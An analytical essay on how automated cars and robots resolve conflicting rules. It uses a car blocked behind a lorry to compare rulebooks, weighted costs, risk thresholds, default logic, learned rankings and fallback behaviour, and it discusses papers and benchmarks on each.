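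Censi and colleagues combine the two methods by allowing a weighted sum only of rules that share a rank. In one test they gave equal rank to a rule against changing lanes close to a junction and a rule against sharp turning, and the weight between them changed the path the car took. NuTonomy's software had about 15 rules at the time. They estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in a dozen or so ranked groups. Summing only within a rank confines mistakes about units to a single group. It does not help with the lorry if the two rules are in different groups, because a tenth of a second over the line could still outweigh an hour of standing.

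### Suspending a norm for a limited time

An older approach puts a price on each moment for which an agent sets a norm aside. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, tried it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. At every time step, the robot either keeps or suspends each of its norms, and suspending one costs that norm's weight. Later suspensions count for less:

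$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, W_t$$

*W*ₜ is the total weight of the norms suspended at step *t*, and *γ* is a discount factor, which Kasenberg and Scheutz set to 0.99. The norms' weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking over people, 200 for not damaging the robot and 40,000 for not letting people get hurt.

In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting carries a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, far less than the 200 for damage, so the robot lets the puddle dry. In another, the floor is covered in broken glass and there is a 12.5% chance at each step that a person will walk in. Ignoring the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, but that penalty is only 200, so the robot vacuums.

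In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person instead, though doing so will probably interrupt a phone call. The expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, for a total of 103.96. This is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass where it is.

That last decision depends heavily on the discount factor. If *γ* were 0.995, leaving the glass forever would count for 200 and the total would rise to about 204, so the robot would vacuum even though nobody's norms had changed. In the lorry case, a *γ* of 0.99 per second would shrink the 180 seconds of waiting to about 84 and leave the 4 seconds of crossing close to 4. The car would then cross only if the law's weight were less than about 21 times the safety rule's, instead of 45. It is hard to see why the second minute of standing in a live lane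 should matter less than the first. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future violations is debatable. They used it to keep the total finite when a violation never ends, which is not a concern with a lorry that will move in three minutes.

Their method also becomes impractical with more than a few norms, because its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. They left strict ranking for future work.

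### When a breach is only possible

So far the planner has known how badly each trajectory breaks each rule. On a real road, that depends on what other people do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends rulebooks to such cases by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure reduces the range of possible breaches to one number, such as the average or the worst case. Only the part above the threshold counts:

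$$r_{\text{risk}}(x) = \max\{\rho_r(x) - \gamma_r,\ 0\}$$

Here *ρ*ᵣ*(x)* is the risk that trajectory *x* breaks rule *r*, and *γ*ᵣ is now the threshold for that rule.

The threshold addresses the complaint that lower rules hardly ever matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting behind the lorry carries a 2 in 10 million chance of a collision and crossing carries a 3 in 10 million chance. If a collision rule ranks first and has no threshold, the car waits, even though its developers ranked the standing rule above the solid-line rule. If the threshold is 1 in a million, both options pass, so the standing rule determines the choice and the car crosses. A threshold on the solid-line rule could similarly allow a tyre to touch the paint for a tenth of a second. However, somebody has to choose these numbers, and a risk just above the threshold can determine the outcome when a risk just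 below it would not.

Wongpiromsarn's own example shows how much the numbers matter. A car is driving at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a small chance that one will step into the road, and it rises if the car slows down, because some pedestrians will think the car is giving way. The collision rule measures the square of the speed at impact.

| What the car does | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Breach if that happens | Average breach |
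|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slows gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its speed but moves over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

The ordering puts avoiding collisions first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. If the developers accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed. If they do not accept that risk, the car brakes hard, or moves over if the lane-keeping threshold allows a deviation of 1 metre. Slowing gently makes any collision milder but ten times as likely, so on average it is worse than doing nothing. The car still slows gently if the developers consider only the worst case and set the collision threshold at 200. Any of the four options can therefore be best under the same ordering, depending on the choice of risk measure and thresholds.

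A regulator that prescribed only an ordering would therefore leave much of the car's behaviour to the manufacturer. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could specify a rulebook for judging trips afterwards, and that designers could add the risk measures for planning. This division is convenient, but it would leave some of the most important decisions to the designers.

### Applying an ordering in real time

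A planner has to search a vast number of trajectories several times a second, which is much harder than comparing four. Under a strict ranking, it has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each rule. It first finds the best result for the top rule, then holds that result fixed while it improves the result for the next rule, and so on down the list.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that saves time by solving a single problem with very unequal weights. The controller, developed at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, sorts its rules into four tiers and gives safety a weight of 100 million, traffic regulations 100,000, comfort 100 and efficiency 1. It squares each breach before multiplying it by the weight.

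They say this favours the higher tiers without guaranteeing them priority. Going 10 centimetres past the limit set for the road edge, a safety rule, adds a penalty of 100 million × 0.1² = 1 million. Exceeding the speed limit by about 3.2 m/s, or 11 km/h, adds 100,000 × 3.2², which is also about 1 million. The car would therefore go 10 centimetres past the edge limit if staying within it required speeding by more than about 11 km/h. Because the breaches are squared, very small ones add almost no penalty.

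Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. Its compliance across 16 safety and traffic rules was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the original human driving. Two simpler planners scored 91.8% and 91.5%. Giving all four tiers the same weight widened the controller's gap with the human driving from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 100 million widened the gap slightly more, so the benefit came from the ordering and not from heavier penalties.

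These averages overstate compliance because they count moments when a rule doesn't apply as compliance. Good results on some rules also hide poor results on others. Staying on drivable surfaces is one of the highest-ranking rules, but the controller did so only 97.1% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the human driving.

Computing time was less of a problem. The controller replans ten times a second, and on a workstation it typically needed 28 milliseconds. A few hard scenes took much longer, up to 5.7 seconds, so the researchers set it to stop after about 90 milliseconds and use the best trajectory found so far. It reached that limit in about 12% of cases.

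Another limitation in the lorry case is that the controller looks only three seconds ahead. Within that window, waiting means up to 3 seconds of standing and crossing means up to 3 seconds over the line. A weighted planner would not account for the full 180-second wait, so it would keep waiting if the law had even a slightly larger weight than the safety rule. A comparison over the full wait would let it cross even with the law weighted up to 45 times as heavily. A strict ranking would give the same answer over 3 seconds as over 180.

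A second paper by Wongpiromsarn (2026), *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, keeps the strict ranking. Its algorithm works down the rules from the top. At each level, it discards the regions of the search space that cannot contain the best option and passes the rest to the next level. Once a rule's risk is below its threshold, the algorithm stops reducing it. It can also stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best one.

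The test was a simulated merge onto a motorway between two other cars. The top rule was to avoid a collision, followed by not making the car behind brake too hard, with a three-second gap and a comfortable drive ranked below. The first trajectory the algorithm tried satisfied the collision rule but would have made the car behind brake slightly too hard. The algorithm eliminated the excess braking in under a millisecond and reached its final answer within 22 milliseconds. These times exclude the roughly 370 risk estimates that each run needed, which a real car would also have to compute. The result suggests that a car could apply a strict ranking while driving, but does not yet demonstrate it.

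### Whether AI models can apply a hierarchy

Some developers want multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, to make driving decisions. Such a model has no explicit rulebook, so it has to be tested to see whether it ranks conflicting rules correctly. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with about 70,000 multiple-choice questions on the traffic rules of five countries. Each question comes with four images from a driving simulator and four possible answers. The questions have five levels of difficulty, from a single rule at the first level to conflicting rules at the fifth, for instance when one rule requires an action that another forbids.

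For the fifth level, the correct answer follows from a fixed ordering:

1. Pedestrian safety
2. Making way for emergency vehicles
3. Directions from someone controlling traffic on the spot
4. Traffic lights
5. Traffic signs
6. Road markings
7. Right of way between road users
8. Defensive driving
9. Emergency exceptions

In the lorry case, the solid line is a road marking and the manufacturer's standing rule would probably count as defensive driving, so the car should wait. Putting emergency exceptions at the bottom of the ordering is odd, because an exception that gives way to every rule cannot excuse anyone from following one.

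Ma and colleagues tested 14 models, nearly all from 2025. GPT-5 pro did best, scoring 86.9% on single rules but only 44.2% on conflicts. The weakest model scored 25.1% on conflicts, no better than guessing. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts only to 47.4%, so misreading the images was not the main difficulty. Thirty human drivers answered a sample of 100 questions from each level and got more than 98% right.

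The scores measure agreement with the answer key, which is not quite the same as the ability to apply an ordering. A model that ranked defensive driving above road markings would lose points even if it applied its own ranking perfectly. But the human drivers' result suggests that most of the answers are fairly intuitive, so unusual rankings probably don't explain all of the errors. Ma and colleagues also trained five smaller models on the same kind of question, which gave those models a chance to learn the ordering. The best model's score on conflicts rose from 35.0% to 60.2%, still far below the human drivers' score.

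Ma and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5 pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all judged its answer valid. When the same three models answered the questions themselves, they got more than half of the conflict questions wrong. Either the check was lenient, or approving a ranking was much easier for these models than working one out. All three are well behind current models, so their scores are a poor guide to what a car built on a language model could do today.

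## What happens when no priority ordering is given

In the bare variant of the lorry case, nobody has stated whether the solid-line rule or the standing rule takes priority. The car still has to wait or cross. Which it does depends on how its developers built the software, and they may have made the decisive design choice for an unrelated reason.

### Two defensible sets of rules

The philosopher John Horty has developed a logic for reasoning with conflicting rules. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, he treats reasons as *default rules*, which support a conclusion unless something defeats them. For example, someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can conclude that Tweety flies. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, the stronger default that penguins don't fly overrides the default that birds fly.

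A default theory consists of a set of facts *W*, a set of default rules *D* and a priority order <, where δ < δ′ means that δ′ is the stronger rule. The order may be partial or empty. The lorry case needs two rules, L1 from traffic law and M1 from the manufacturer:

$$\text{L1: } \textit{solid line} \rightarrow \neg c \qquad\qquad \text{M1: } \textit{open lane} \rightarrow \neg s$$

As before, *c* means that the car crosses the line and *s* that it stands in the lane. The facts are that there is a solid line, the lane is open to moving traffic, and *c* ∨ *s* holds, because the lorry prevents the car from avoiding both.

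A *scenario* is any selection of the rules, and represents the ones that a reasoner has decided to rely on. Horty classifies each rule relative to a scenario *S*:

| In scenario *S*, a rule is | if |
|---|---|
| Triggered | its "if" part follows from *W* and the conclusions of the rules in *S* |
| Conflicted | the opposite of its conclusion follows from *W* and the conclusions of the rules in *S* |
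| Defeated | some triggered rule is stronger and supports the opposite conclusion |
| Binding | it is triggered, and neither conflicted nor defeated |

A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. (Horty adds a condition to exclude rules that support only themselves, but it makes no difference here.) There are four possible scenarios with two rules. Both rules are triggered in all four, since the facts alone establish their "if" parts.

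| Scenario | Conflicted | Binding with no ranking | Binding if M1 outranks L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | None | L1 and M1 | M1 |
| L1 only | M1 | **L1** | None |
| M1 only | L1 | **M1** | **M1** |
| L1 and M1 | L1 and M1 | None | None |

Bold type marks the proper scenarios. If the car relies on L1, it keeps off the line and so must stand in the lane, which is the opposite of what M1 requires. M1 is therefore conflicted, and L1 is the only binding rule. If the car relies on M1 instead, L1 is conflicted and M1 is the only binding rule. This gives two proper scenarios, which a ranking of the rules would reduce to one.

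This result depends on how defeat is defined. In his lecture slides, Horty counts a rule as defeated only if the stronger rule's conclusion directly contradicts its own. "Do not stand" contradicts "do not cross" only given the fact that the lorry blocks the lane, so under Horty's definition a ranking would change nothing here. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) include the background facts in the definition, as does the last column of the table.

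### What the car ought to do

Each proper scenario generates an extension, which contains everything that follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions. In one extension the car stands and does not cross the line, while in the other it crosses the line and does not stand. There are two ways to derive obligations from these extensions.

Under the *conflict account*, something ought to be the case if it belongs to *some* extension. The car therefore ought to keep off the line and also ought not to stand, though it cannot do both. It does not follow that the car ought to do both together, because no extension contains both conclusions. Nor does the car acquire unrelated obligations, such as sounding its horn until the battery is flat. The conflict account thus makes precise Williams's view that two conflicting obligations can both remain in force without creating an obligation to do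 both.

Under the *disjunctive account*, something ought to be the case only if it belongs to every extension. The car therefore has no obligation to keep off the line and no obligation to avoid standing, but it ought to avoid one breach or the other.

Baum and colleagues mistakenly swap "each" and "any" when they define the two accounts. Horty, in his slides, derives conflicting oughts from what is in some extension, and Thomason describes the two approaches as Horty does in a review of Horty's 2012 book, *Reasons as Defaults*. The mistake doesn't affect Baum and colleagues' design, because it uses the disjunctive formula for what the agent ought to do.

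The disjunctive obligation is weak, but it still forbids the car from pulling halfway over the line and stopping there, which would break both rules. The conflict account is less helpful because it also makes standing and crossing obligatory, since the first extension contains "the car stands" and the second contains "the car crosses". Stopping astride the line would satisfy these two obligations and break the other two. Waiting and crossing would each also satisfy two and break two, so a program that only counted obligations could not identify stopping astride the line as the worst of the three.

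There is also some doubt about whether the disjunctive obligation follows. Horty calls a conclusion *floating* if every extension contains it but each supports it by a different argument. In one of his examples, a brother and sister disagree about which of their elderly parents will leave half a million dollars to a third sibling. The brother and sister are both usually reliable, and on either story the third sibling inherits enough to buy a yacht. Putting down a deposit would still be rash, because both stories could be wrong. "Avoid at least one breach" is also a floating conclusion, since it rests on traffic law in one extension and on the manufacturer's rule in the other. If the software accepted only arguments common to both extensions, the car would have no driving obligations.

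Accepting the floating conclusion seems more reasonable in the lorry case, because the two driving rules are both in force, whereas the yacht case depends on which of two incompatible reports is true. But a planner cannot carry out "wait or cross" as a manoeuvre. Thomason makes the general point that an agent that has to act needs a specific plan, and what several alternative plans have in common may not be a coherent plan. Horty lists a third response, picking one proper scenario arbitrarily, and comments "Sensible, actually", though he adds that it is hard to turn into a rule of logical consequence.

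### A rulebook with a gap

Rulebooks can also leave two rules unranked. Censi and colleagues first present their overtaking example without ranking lane keeping against obstacle clearance. For simplicity, they score each rule except path length as 0 if the trajectory complies and 1 if it doesn't.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stop behind the vehicle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
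| *b*: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c*: pass over the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third shortest |
| *d*: pass over the boundary on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The other three trajectories beat *a* because blockage is the top rule. Trajectory *c* beats *d* because the two differ only in length. But *b* breaks the clearance rule more than *c* does, *c* breaks the lane-keeping rule more than *b* does, and neither does better on any higher rule to make up for it. The rulebook therefore eliminates *a* and *d* but can't rank *b* against *c*.

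The choice between them stays open until the developers rank lane keeping against clearance. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority never overturns a strict preference already in the rulebook. In this example, *a* stays last and *c* stays ahead of *d* whatever the developers decide.

The same method gives useful results for the lorry. Suppose the car has three options:

| Option | Seconds standing | Seconds over the line |
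|---|---|---|
| Wait for the lorry to leave | 180 | 0 |
| Cross at once | 0 | 4 |
| Wait a minute, then cross | 60 | 4 |

If the two rules are unranked, staying behind the lorry and crossing the line at once are incomparable. Waiting a minute and then crossing is strictly worse than crossing at once, because the car spends just as long over the line and stands for an extra minute. Morignot and Nashashibi's human driver, who waits for a while and then drives round, therefore chooses an option that would not be best however the rules were ranked. This judgement seems too harsh if the driver is waiting to find out whether the lorry will move off. The comparison leaves out that reason for waiting because it treats each outcome as known in advance.

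Declaring the two rules equally important would not settle the choice between waiting and crossing either. In a rulebook, a smaller breach of one rule can compensate for a larger breach of another only if the first rule ranks strictly higher. The two options remain incomparable until the developers rank the rules or combine them into a weighted sum.

Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as an advantage because they leave details that nobody cares about to the implementation. This is reasonable for small differences in path length, but less so for the lorry, where the gap concerns which people the car puts at risk. In their own process, though, developers resolve all remaining ambiguities, making the order total, before the planner uses it.

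### When every manoeuvre is forbidden

If the developers make both rules hard constraints, the car has no permitted manoeuvre. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes the same problem for a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The robot can knock someone off the bridge into the river, and other people sometimes fall in and drown unless it pulls them out. If a designer sets the limit for each kind of harm to zero, the robot may face situations in which every action is forbidden, including standing still.

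The designer could instead allow no pushing and one drowning. Dargasz presents this as a way to prioritise avoiding direct harm, and it amounts to a ranking expressed as two numbers. For the lorry, the constraints would be

$$t_{\text{line}} \le b_l \quad \text{and} \quad t_{\text{stand}} \le b_s$$

where the left-hand sides are the seconds spent over the line and the seconds spent standing. With both limits at zero, nothing is permitted. If *b*ₗ is 4 and *b*ₛ is 0, the car crosses, and if *b*ₗ is 0 and *b*ₛ is 180, it waits. With *b*ₗ at 0 and *b*ₛ at 60, it waits for a minute and then runs out of permitted options. If the limits are 4 and 180, both manoeuvres are permitted and the car would presumably cross, because that gets the passengers to their destination sooner. An engineer who adjusts a limit just to stop the software from reporting an error may therefore decide which rule prevails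 without realising it.

Some learning systems enforce constraints with a *shield*, which either removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses or replaces a forbidden choice with a safe default. Neither method helps when two absolute rules conflict and every action breaks at least one of them. The first leaves the agent with no actions to choose from, and the second substitutes a default that also breaks a rule.

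A shield can also leave a robot stuck when there is no dilemma. One of Dargasz's tests had two bridges, with a person standing permanently on one of them. The robot had trained without the shield and learned a route over the occupied bridge. With the shield on, it kept trying to enter that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 attempts. After training with the shield on, it used the other bridge and delivered every time without pushing anyone. A car stopped behind a lorry may likewise have a good way out that its planner never learned to use.

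### Picking at random and learning from corrections

Baum and colleagues adopt Horty's option of arbitrary choice. They combine his logic with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties, and use the same bridge as their example. Their agent starts with no moral rules and repeats these steps:

1. It lists the morally relevant facts, such as a person on the bridge or a person in the water.
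2. From a list that Baum and colleagues assume it already has, it looks up the next actions that would begin to fulfil each obligation. If no action suits all the obligations, it records that they are incompatible.
3. It finds the proper scenarios and, if there are several, picks one at random.
4. It takes an action that fits every obligation in that scenario.
5. If a "moral judge" objects, it adds the judge's reason to its rules and ranks that rule above those it had relied on.

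The judge can be a person or a program. Suppose the agent has learned to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but has not ranked these two rules. Someone is drowning, and the only way to reach them is over an occupied bridge. The agent happens to pick the waiting rule, so it stays off the bridge. The judge tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent then ranks rescue above waiting, so the same conflict now has only one proper scenario.

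The Jiminy Advisor needed somebody to supply the list of incompatible conclusions. In Step 2, this agent finds the incompatibilities itself, but somebody still has to supply the suitable actions for every situation. Baum and colleagues leave having the agent learn them to future work. In the bare variant of the lorry case, no action satisfies both rules, but in the shoulder variant, steering towards the shoulder would begin to satisfy both, so the software would find no conflict.

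The random choice is harder to apply on a road. In Baum and colleagues' algorithm, the agent draws again at every step. A car that replans ten times a second and tosses a fair coin each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of waiting for one second, so it will almost always start to cross. It might then draw the waiting rule when two of its wheels are over the line, and stop there. To give the two manoeuvres equal chances, the car would have to draw once, when it first detects the conflict, and keep to the result.

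Learning from corrections causes other problems. A correction carries no information about degree, so a judge who objects to a car waiting just after a blind bend also teaches it to cross on an empty straight road. Judges may also disagree. If a second judge later objects to crossing, the algorithm adds the new ranking without removing the old one, so each rule outranks the other. By Horty's definitions, both rules are then defeated and the only proper scenario is the empty one. The car would have no obligation under either rule and could do whatever suited the journey. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future work.

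*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a later design of the same general kind, which also relies on corrections from outside. It suggests that these could come from a human overseer, an expert committee or a specialised system of norms.

### The bridge experiments

Dargasz built a version of this agent and tested it in a small grid world. The agent had to cross a bridge that a person was also crossing, while a second person walked along the far shore towards a spot where they would fall in. Separate neural networks learned to make deliveries, to rescue people and to recognise actions likely to push someone off the bridge. An automated judge then taught the agent to rank rescue first by giving it feedback for 100 episodes.

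Dargasz compared this agent with one that had no explicit rules and learned from a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing. Both agents then went through 1,000 test episodes.

| Result in 1,000 episodes | Agent with a learned ranking | Agent trained on a combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
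| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with the ranking detected a conflict in 44 episodes and pushed someone in each, as its ranking required. These figures describe the agent after it had learned the ranking, so they are not evidence about random choice.

The agent trained on the combined reward usually avoided the conflict by standing still for one step, which let the person on the bridge move on and still left time for the rescue. This agent made more rescues than the other, but both rescued someone in every episode in which a rescue was needed. The numbers differed because the first agent had learned where the person would fall in and went there to wait, while the other often finished its delivery, which ended the episode, before anyone needed help.

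The 44 pushes were therefore unnecessary. The ranking didn't serve its own purpose especially well either, because the agent sometimes pushed one person while hurrying to another, then rescued the pushed person first since they were closer.

Dargasz then made the outcomes uncertain but kept the ranking the same throughout. A collision now pushed the other person into the water only half the time, and someone in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. The agent faced the dilemma 1,000 times, pushed someone 456 times and completed 761 rescues. When Dargasz raised the chance of drowning to 30%, the agent pushed someone 450 times and completed only 413 rescues.

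A rough calculation suggests that, if one step were enough to clear the bridge, waiting would have led to about 456 fewer pushes and 76 fewer rescues, a tenth of the 761. At the higher risk of drowning, it would have led to 450 fewer pushes and about 124 fewer rescues. A push is not a death, because the agent can pull that person out too, but waiting still looks better in the first case and probably in the second.

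Dargasz defends the ranking on the grounds that the judge did not know how quickly people drown or how often a collision pushes someone into the water. This is a fair defence of the judge's first decision, but it would be a poor one for a manufacturer whose cars had already faced the same conflict a thousand times. Dargasz accepts that real-world statistics should inform the judge.

### When waiting removes the conflict

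The conflict on the bridge arose partly from the wording of the rescue obligation. The agent had to rescue people *as quickly as possible*, which left it only one permitted action at each step. If it had only needed to rescue them *before they drowned*, it could have waited for the bridge to clear and met both obligations. The standing rule can take similar forms.

| Version of the standing rule | Does it conflict with the solid line? |
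|---|---|
| Never stand in an open lane | Yes, as soon as the car stops |
| Stand for no more than 60 seconds | Yes, if the lorry stays longer |
| Stand for no more than 200 seconds | No, because the lorry leaves after 180 |
| Leave the lane eventually | Not at any particular moment |

A car bound only by "leave eventually" could wait indefinitely without breaking any constraint, since it could always leave later. Dargasz points out that a limit on bad outcomes cannot enforce an obligation like this.

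Relaxing the rule has a drawback, because leaving sooner is still better than leaving later. With a limit of 200 seconds, the car would have no reason under the standing rule to leave after 10 seconds, even if it could do so lawfully. Choosing the limit is a moral decision, which Dargasz thinks programmers should not make by themselves. The limit also has to appear in the car's explanation of its actions. If the log records only that the car complied with the standing rule, a driver who has just braked hard behind it will reasonably think the log is wrong.

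### Why stopping is not neutral

Engineers usually give an automated car a fallback for situations that its normal software cannot handle. The car may stop in a "minimal risk condition" or contact a human. Stopping is often a sensible response to a faulty sensor, but behind the lorry it is one of the two options in dispute, because the manufacturer's rule forbids stopping in the lane.

If the software detects the conflict, gives no answer and stops the car, the car behaves as if someone had ranked traffic law first. It would also stop if the conflicting norm were a company rule against driving through deep puddles. A fallback that always stops in the lane therefore ranks the rule against standing there below every rule that might keep the car in place. The developers may not have intended this ranking, and nobody would find it in the list of priorities.

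Dargasz justifies the random choice as a way to prevent inaction, citing Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between two equally tempting piles of hay. Doing nothing is a third option for the donkey, and clearly the worst, but on the bridge and behind the lorry it is one of the two options. The random choice ensures that the software reaches a decision, but half the time that decision is to do nothing.

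Stopping may still seem less blameworthy, because many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philosophers disagree about whether that distinction matters morally, and even if it does, it gives little support to stopping here. Dargasz distinguishes harms that would happen without the agent, such as a drowning, from harms that only the agent's presence makes possible, such as pushing someone off the bridge. A collision with the stationary car is the second kind of harm. A driver coming round the bend might have hit the lorry anyway, but could hit the car only because it had stopped there.

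Asking a remote operator lets a person weigh the circumstances, as Ross recommended, but it takes time. If the operator takes 30 seconds to tell the car to cross, and the car then spends 4 seconds over the line, it has broken both rules, whereas crossing at once would have broken only the solid-line rule. The operator's judgement may justify the delay, particularly if the car has misread the situation. The delay would matter less if the car asked earlier. At 50 km/h, a car that recognises the stationary lorry from 200 metres away has about 14 seconds before it gets there.

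The operator still needs some basis for the decision. If the company has given its operators no guidance, they have no priority ordering either, and different operators may make different choices.

### Whether a car can drive without an ordering

When two rules conflict and nobody has written down which takes priority, a moving car still has to act, and one of the rules gives way each time. This doesn't mean that every car has a priority ordering, because an ordering also implies something about what the car would do on other occasions.

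| Design | What decides between waiting and crossing | Would the car do the same next time? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial rulebook used without completing it | The order in which the planner considers trajectories | Only if that order is the same |
| Hard constraints with a stop as fallback | The fallback | Yes |
| Random choice | The draw | Not necessarily |
| Remote operator | The operator on duty | Not necessarily |

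When a partial rulebook leaves two conflicting rules unranked, the car's behaviour can depend on the order in which its planner considers the options. Suppose the planner keeps the best trajectory found so far and replaces it only with a strictly better one. If neither waiting nor crossing is strictly better than the other, the car does whichever the planner considers first. A software update that changed the sequence to speed up planning could therefore reverse the car's behaviour, and no single ranking of the two rules would describe what it did both before and after the update.

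A running car with no priority ordering must still choose when its rules conflict. If it stops by default, its behaviour follows a ranking that the specification doesn't state. If it chooses at random or by an accidental search order, it favours one rule each time but has no consistent ranking. The difference may matter little to the people at risk, but it matters a great deal to engineers. They can find and correct a hidden ranking by testing the car, whereas one test of an inconsistent car is a poor guide to the next.

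### A random draw or an arbitrary rule

If the developers have no good reason to prefer either norm, they can let the car choose at random or have it follow a fixed, arbitrary rule, such as "always wait". The main advantage of choosing at random is fairness. A lottery is a natural way to choose between two people with equal claims when only one can be helped. In the lorry case, it would divide the risk between drivers coming from behind and oncoming drivers, whereas always waiting puts the risk on the drivers behind every time.

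This argument is weaker on a road than in a lifeboat. Most drivers are sometimes behind a stationary car and sometimes in the oncoming lane, so the risk from a fixed rule partly evens out. The two manoeuvres are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. In the invented figures used earlier for thresholds, the chance of a collision is 2 in 10 million for waiting and 3 in 10 million for crossing. An even draw averages 2.5 in 10 million, which is worse than always waiting and better than always crossing. If the developers don't know which manoeuvre is safer, a draw avoids the risk of applying the worse rule to the whole fleet, but the fleet then takes the worse option half the time.

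A draw would also let the company compare the results of waiting and crossing. But if the fleet meets 1,000 lorries a year and the risks are anywhere near those figures, the first collision would be thousands of years away. Near misses would be more informative. Other road users might reasonably object to being part of the experiment.

One advantage of a fixed rule is that other drivers can learn it. If they know whether driverless cars wait behind broken-down vehicles or go round them, they can adjust accordingly, which they can't do if the car chooses at random. Engineers can reproduce a random decision afterwards if the car records the number it drew, but that doesn't help someone who has two seconds to guess what the car will do.

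When a judge corrects the agent, a fixed arbitrary rule also leads to fewer mistakes on average than choosing at random. In the design by Baum and colleagues, the judge intervenes only when the agent chooses wrongly, so an agent that picks the right option by luck learns nothing and picks at random again next time. If it picks once per encounter and the judge is consistent, it will eventually make exactly one mistake. A fixed arbitrary rule has an even chance of being right from the start, in which case it never causes a mistake. Otherwise, the judge corrects it after the first one. The fixed rule therefore causes half a mistake on average, compared with one for the random agent. The difference is small for a robot in a grid world, but on a road each mistake could injure someone.

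Accountability also favours a fixed rule over a random draw. If the car draws L1, traffic law justifies waiting, but if it had drawn M1, the justification would have been the danger of standing in the lane. Neither reason explains why it did one thing and not the other. A fixed rule may be just as arbitrary, but somebody adopted it on a particular date, and a regulator can read it and object before the car reaches the lorry. That advantage disappears if the rule exists only as a fallback that nobody recognised as a choice.

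## Where a priority ordering can come from

A fixed rule such as "always wait" is predictable, but developers presumably also want a reason for it. That reason could come from an agreement between the parties who wrote the rules, from how strongly the law binds drivers to each rule, or from people's opinions about what the car should do.

### Agreement between the rule-givers

The Jiminy Advisor tries to resolve the dilemmas it detects. Liao and colleagues reject letting the parties vote on what is moral, and they reject letting one party always prevail, such as the law over the manufacturer or the user over the regulator. They argue that a party with the sole right to define moral behaviour would end up with a system that served its own interests and played down everyone else's.

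Jiminy instead works in up to three steps. It first compares the parties' finished arguments, then pools their norms, and only then applies rules about whose view prevails. It can stop as soon as no dilemma remains.

In the smart speaker example, the law requires the device to behave lawfully, and the manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission. The user wants it to protect privacy, but also to report grave dangers to the authorities. Comparing the arguments leaves two positions: collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy. Pooling the norms brings in data protection law and makes the conflict worse, leaving three positions.

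The last step adds three ranking rules. If the speaker collects data, the law prevails over the manufacturer. If it has found a threat, the law prevails over the user, and if it hasn't, the user prevails over the law. Only one position remains, in which the speaker obeys the law, including data protection law, and reports the threat. The duty to report came from the user, whom the law outranks here, but it still stands because the only argument against it was the user's own demand for privacy, which the law now overrides.

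The result is a little odd, since the speaker is supposed to comply with data protection law but not protect privacy. This happens because the list of incompatible conclusions wrongly includes obeying the law and protecting privacy as a pair, and an ordering can't correct mistakes in that list.

In the bare variant of the lorry case, comparing the arguments doesn't settle what the car should do, because the solid-line rule and the standing rule defeat each other. Pooling the parties' norms might help if they had more of them. Suppose traffic law lets a vehicle stand in a lane when other drivers have "adequate warning", and only the manufacturer defines this, as hazard lights plus an illuminated roof sign. Together, these two norms permit the car to stand, which cancels the standing rule. The car then waits, without anyone having to rank the parties.

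If pooling fails as well, the car needs ranking rules. They might rank the manufacturer above traffic law in fog or just after a blind bend, and the reverse everywhere else. The car would then cross in fog but wait on a clear, straight road. This partly addresses Ross's point that the weightier duty depends on the circumstances.

Ranking whole parties has awkward consequences, however. In fog, all the manufacturer's obligations, even those unrelated to safety, would prevail over conflicting traffic laws. The ranking also compares only arguments of the same kind, so a manufacturer's permission would defeat a legal obligation even where the law ranks first.

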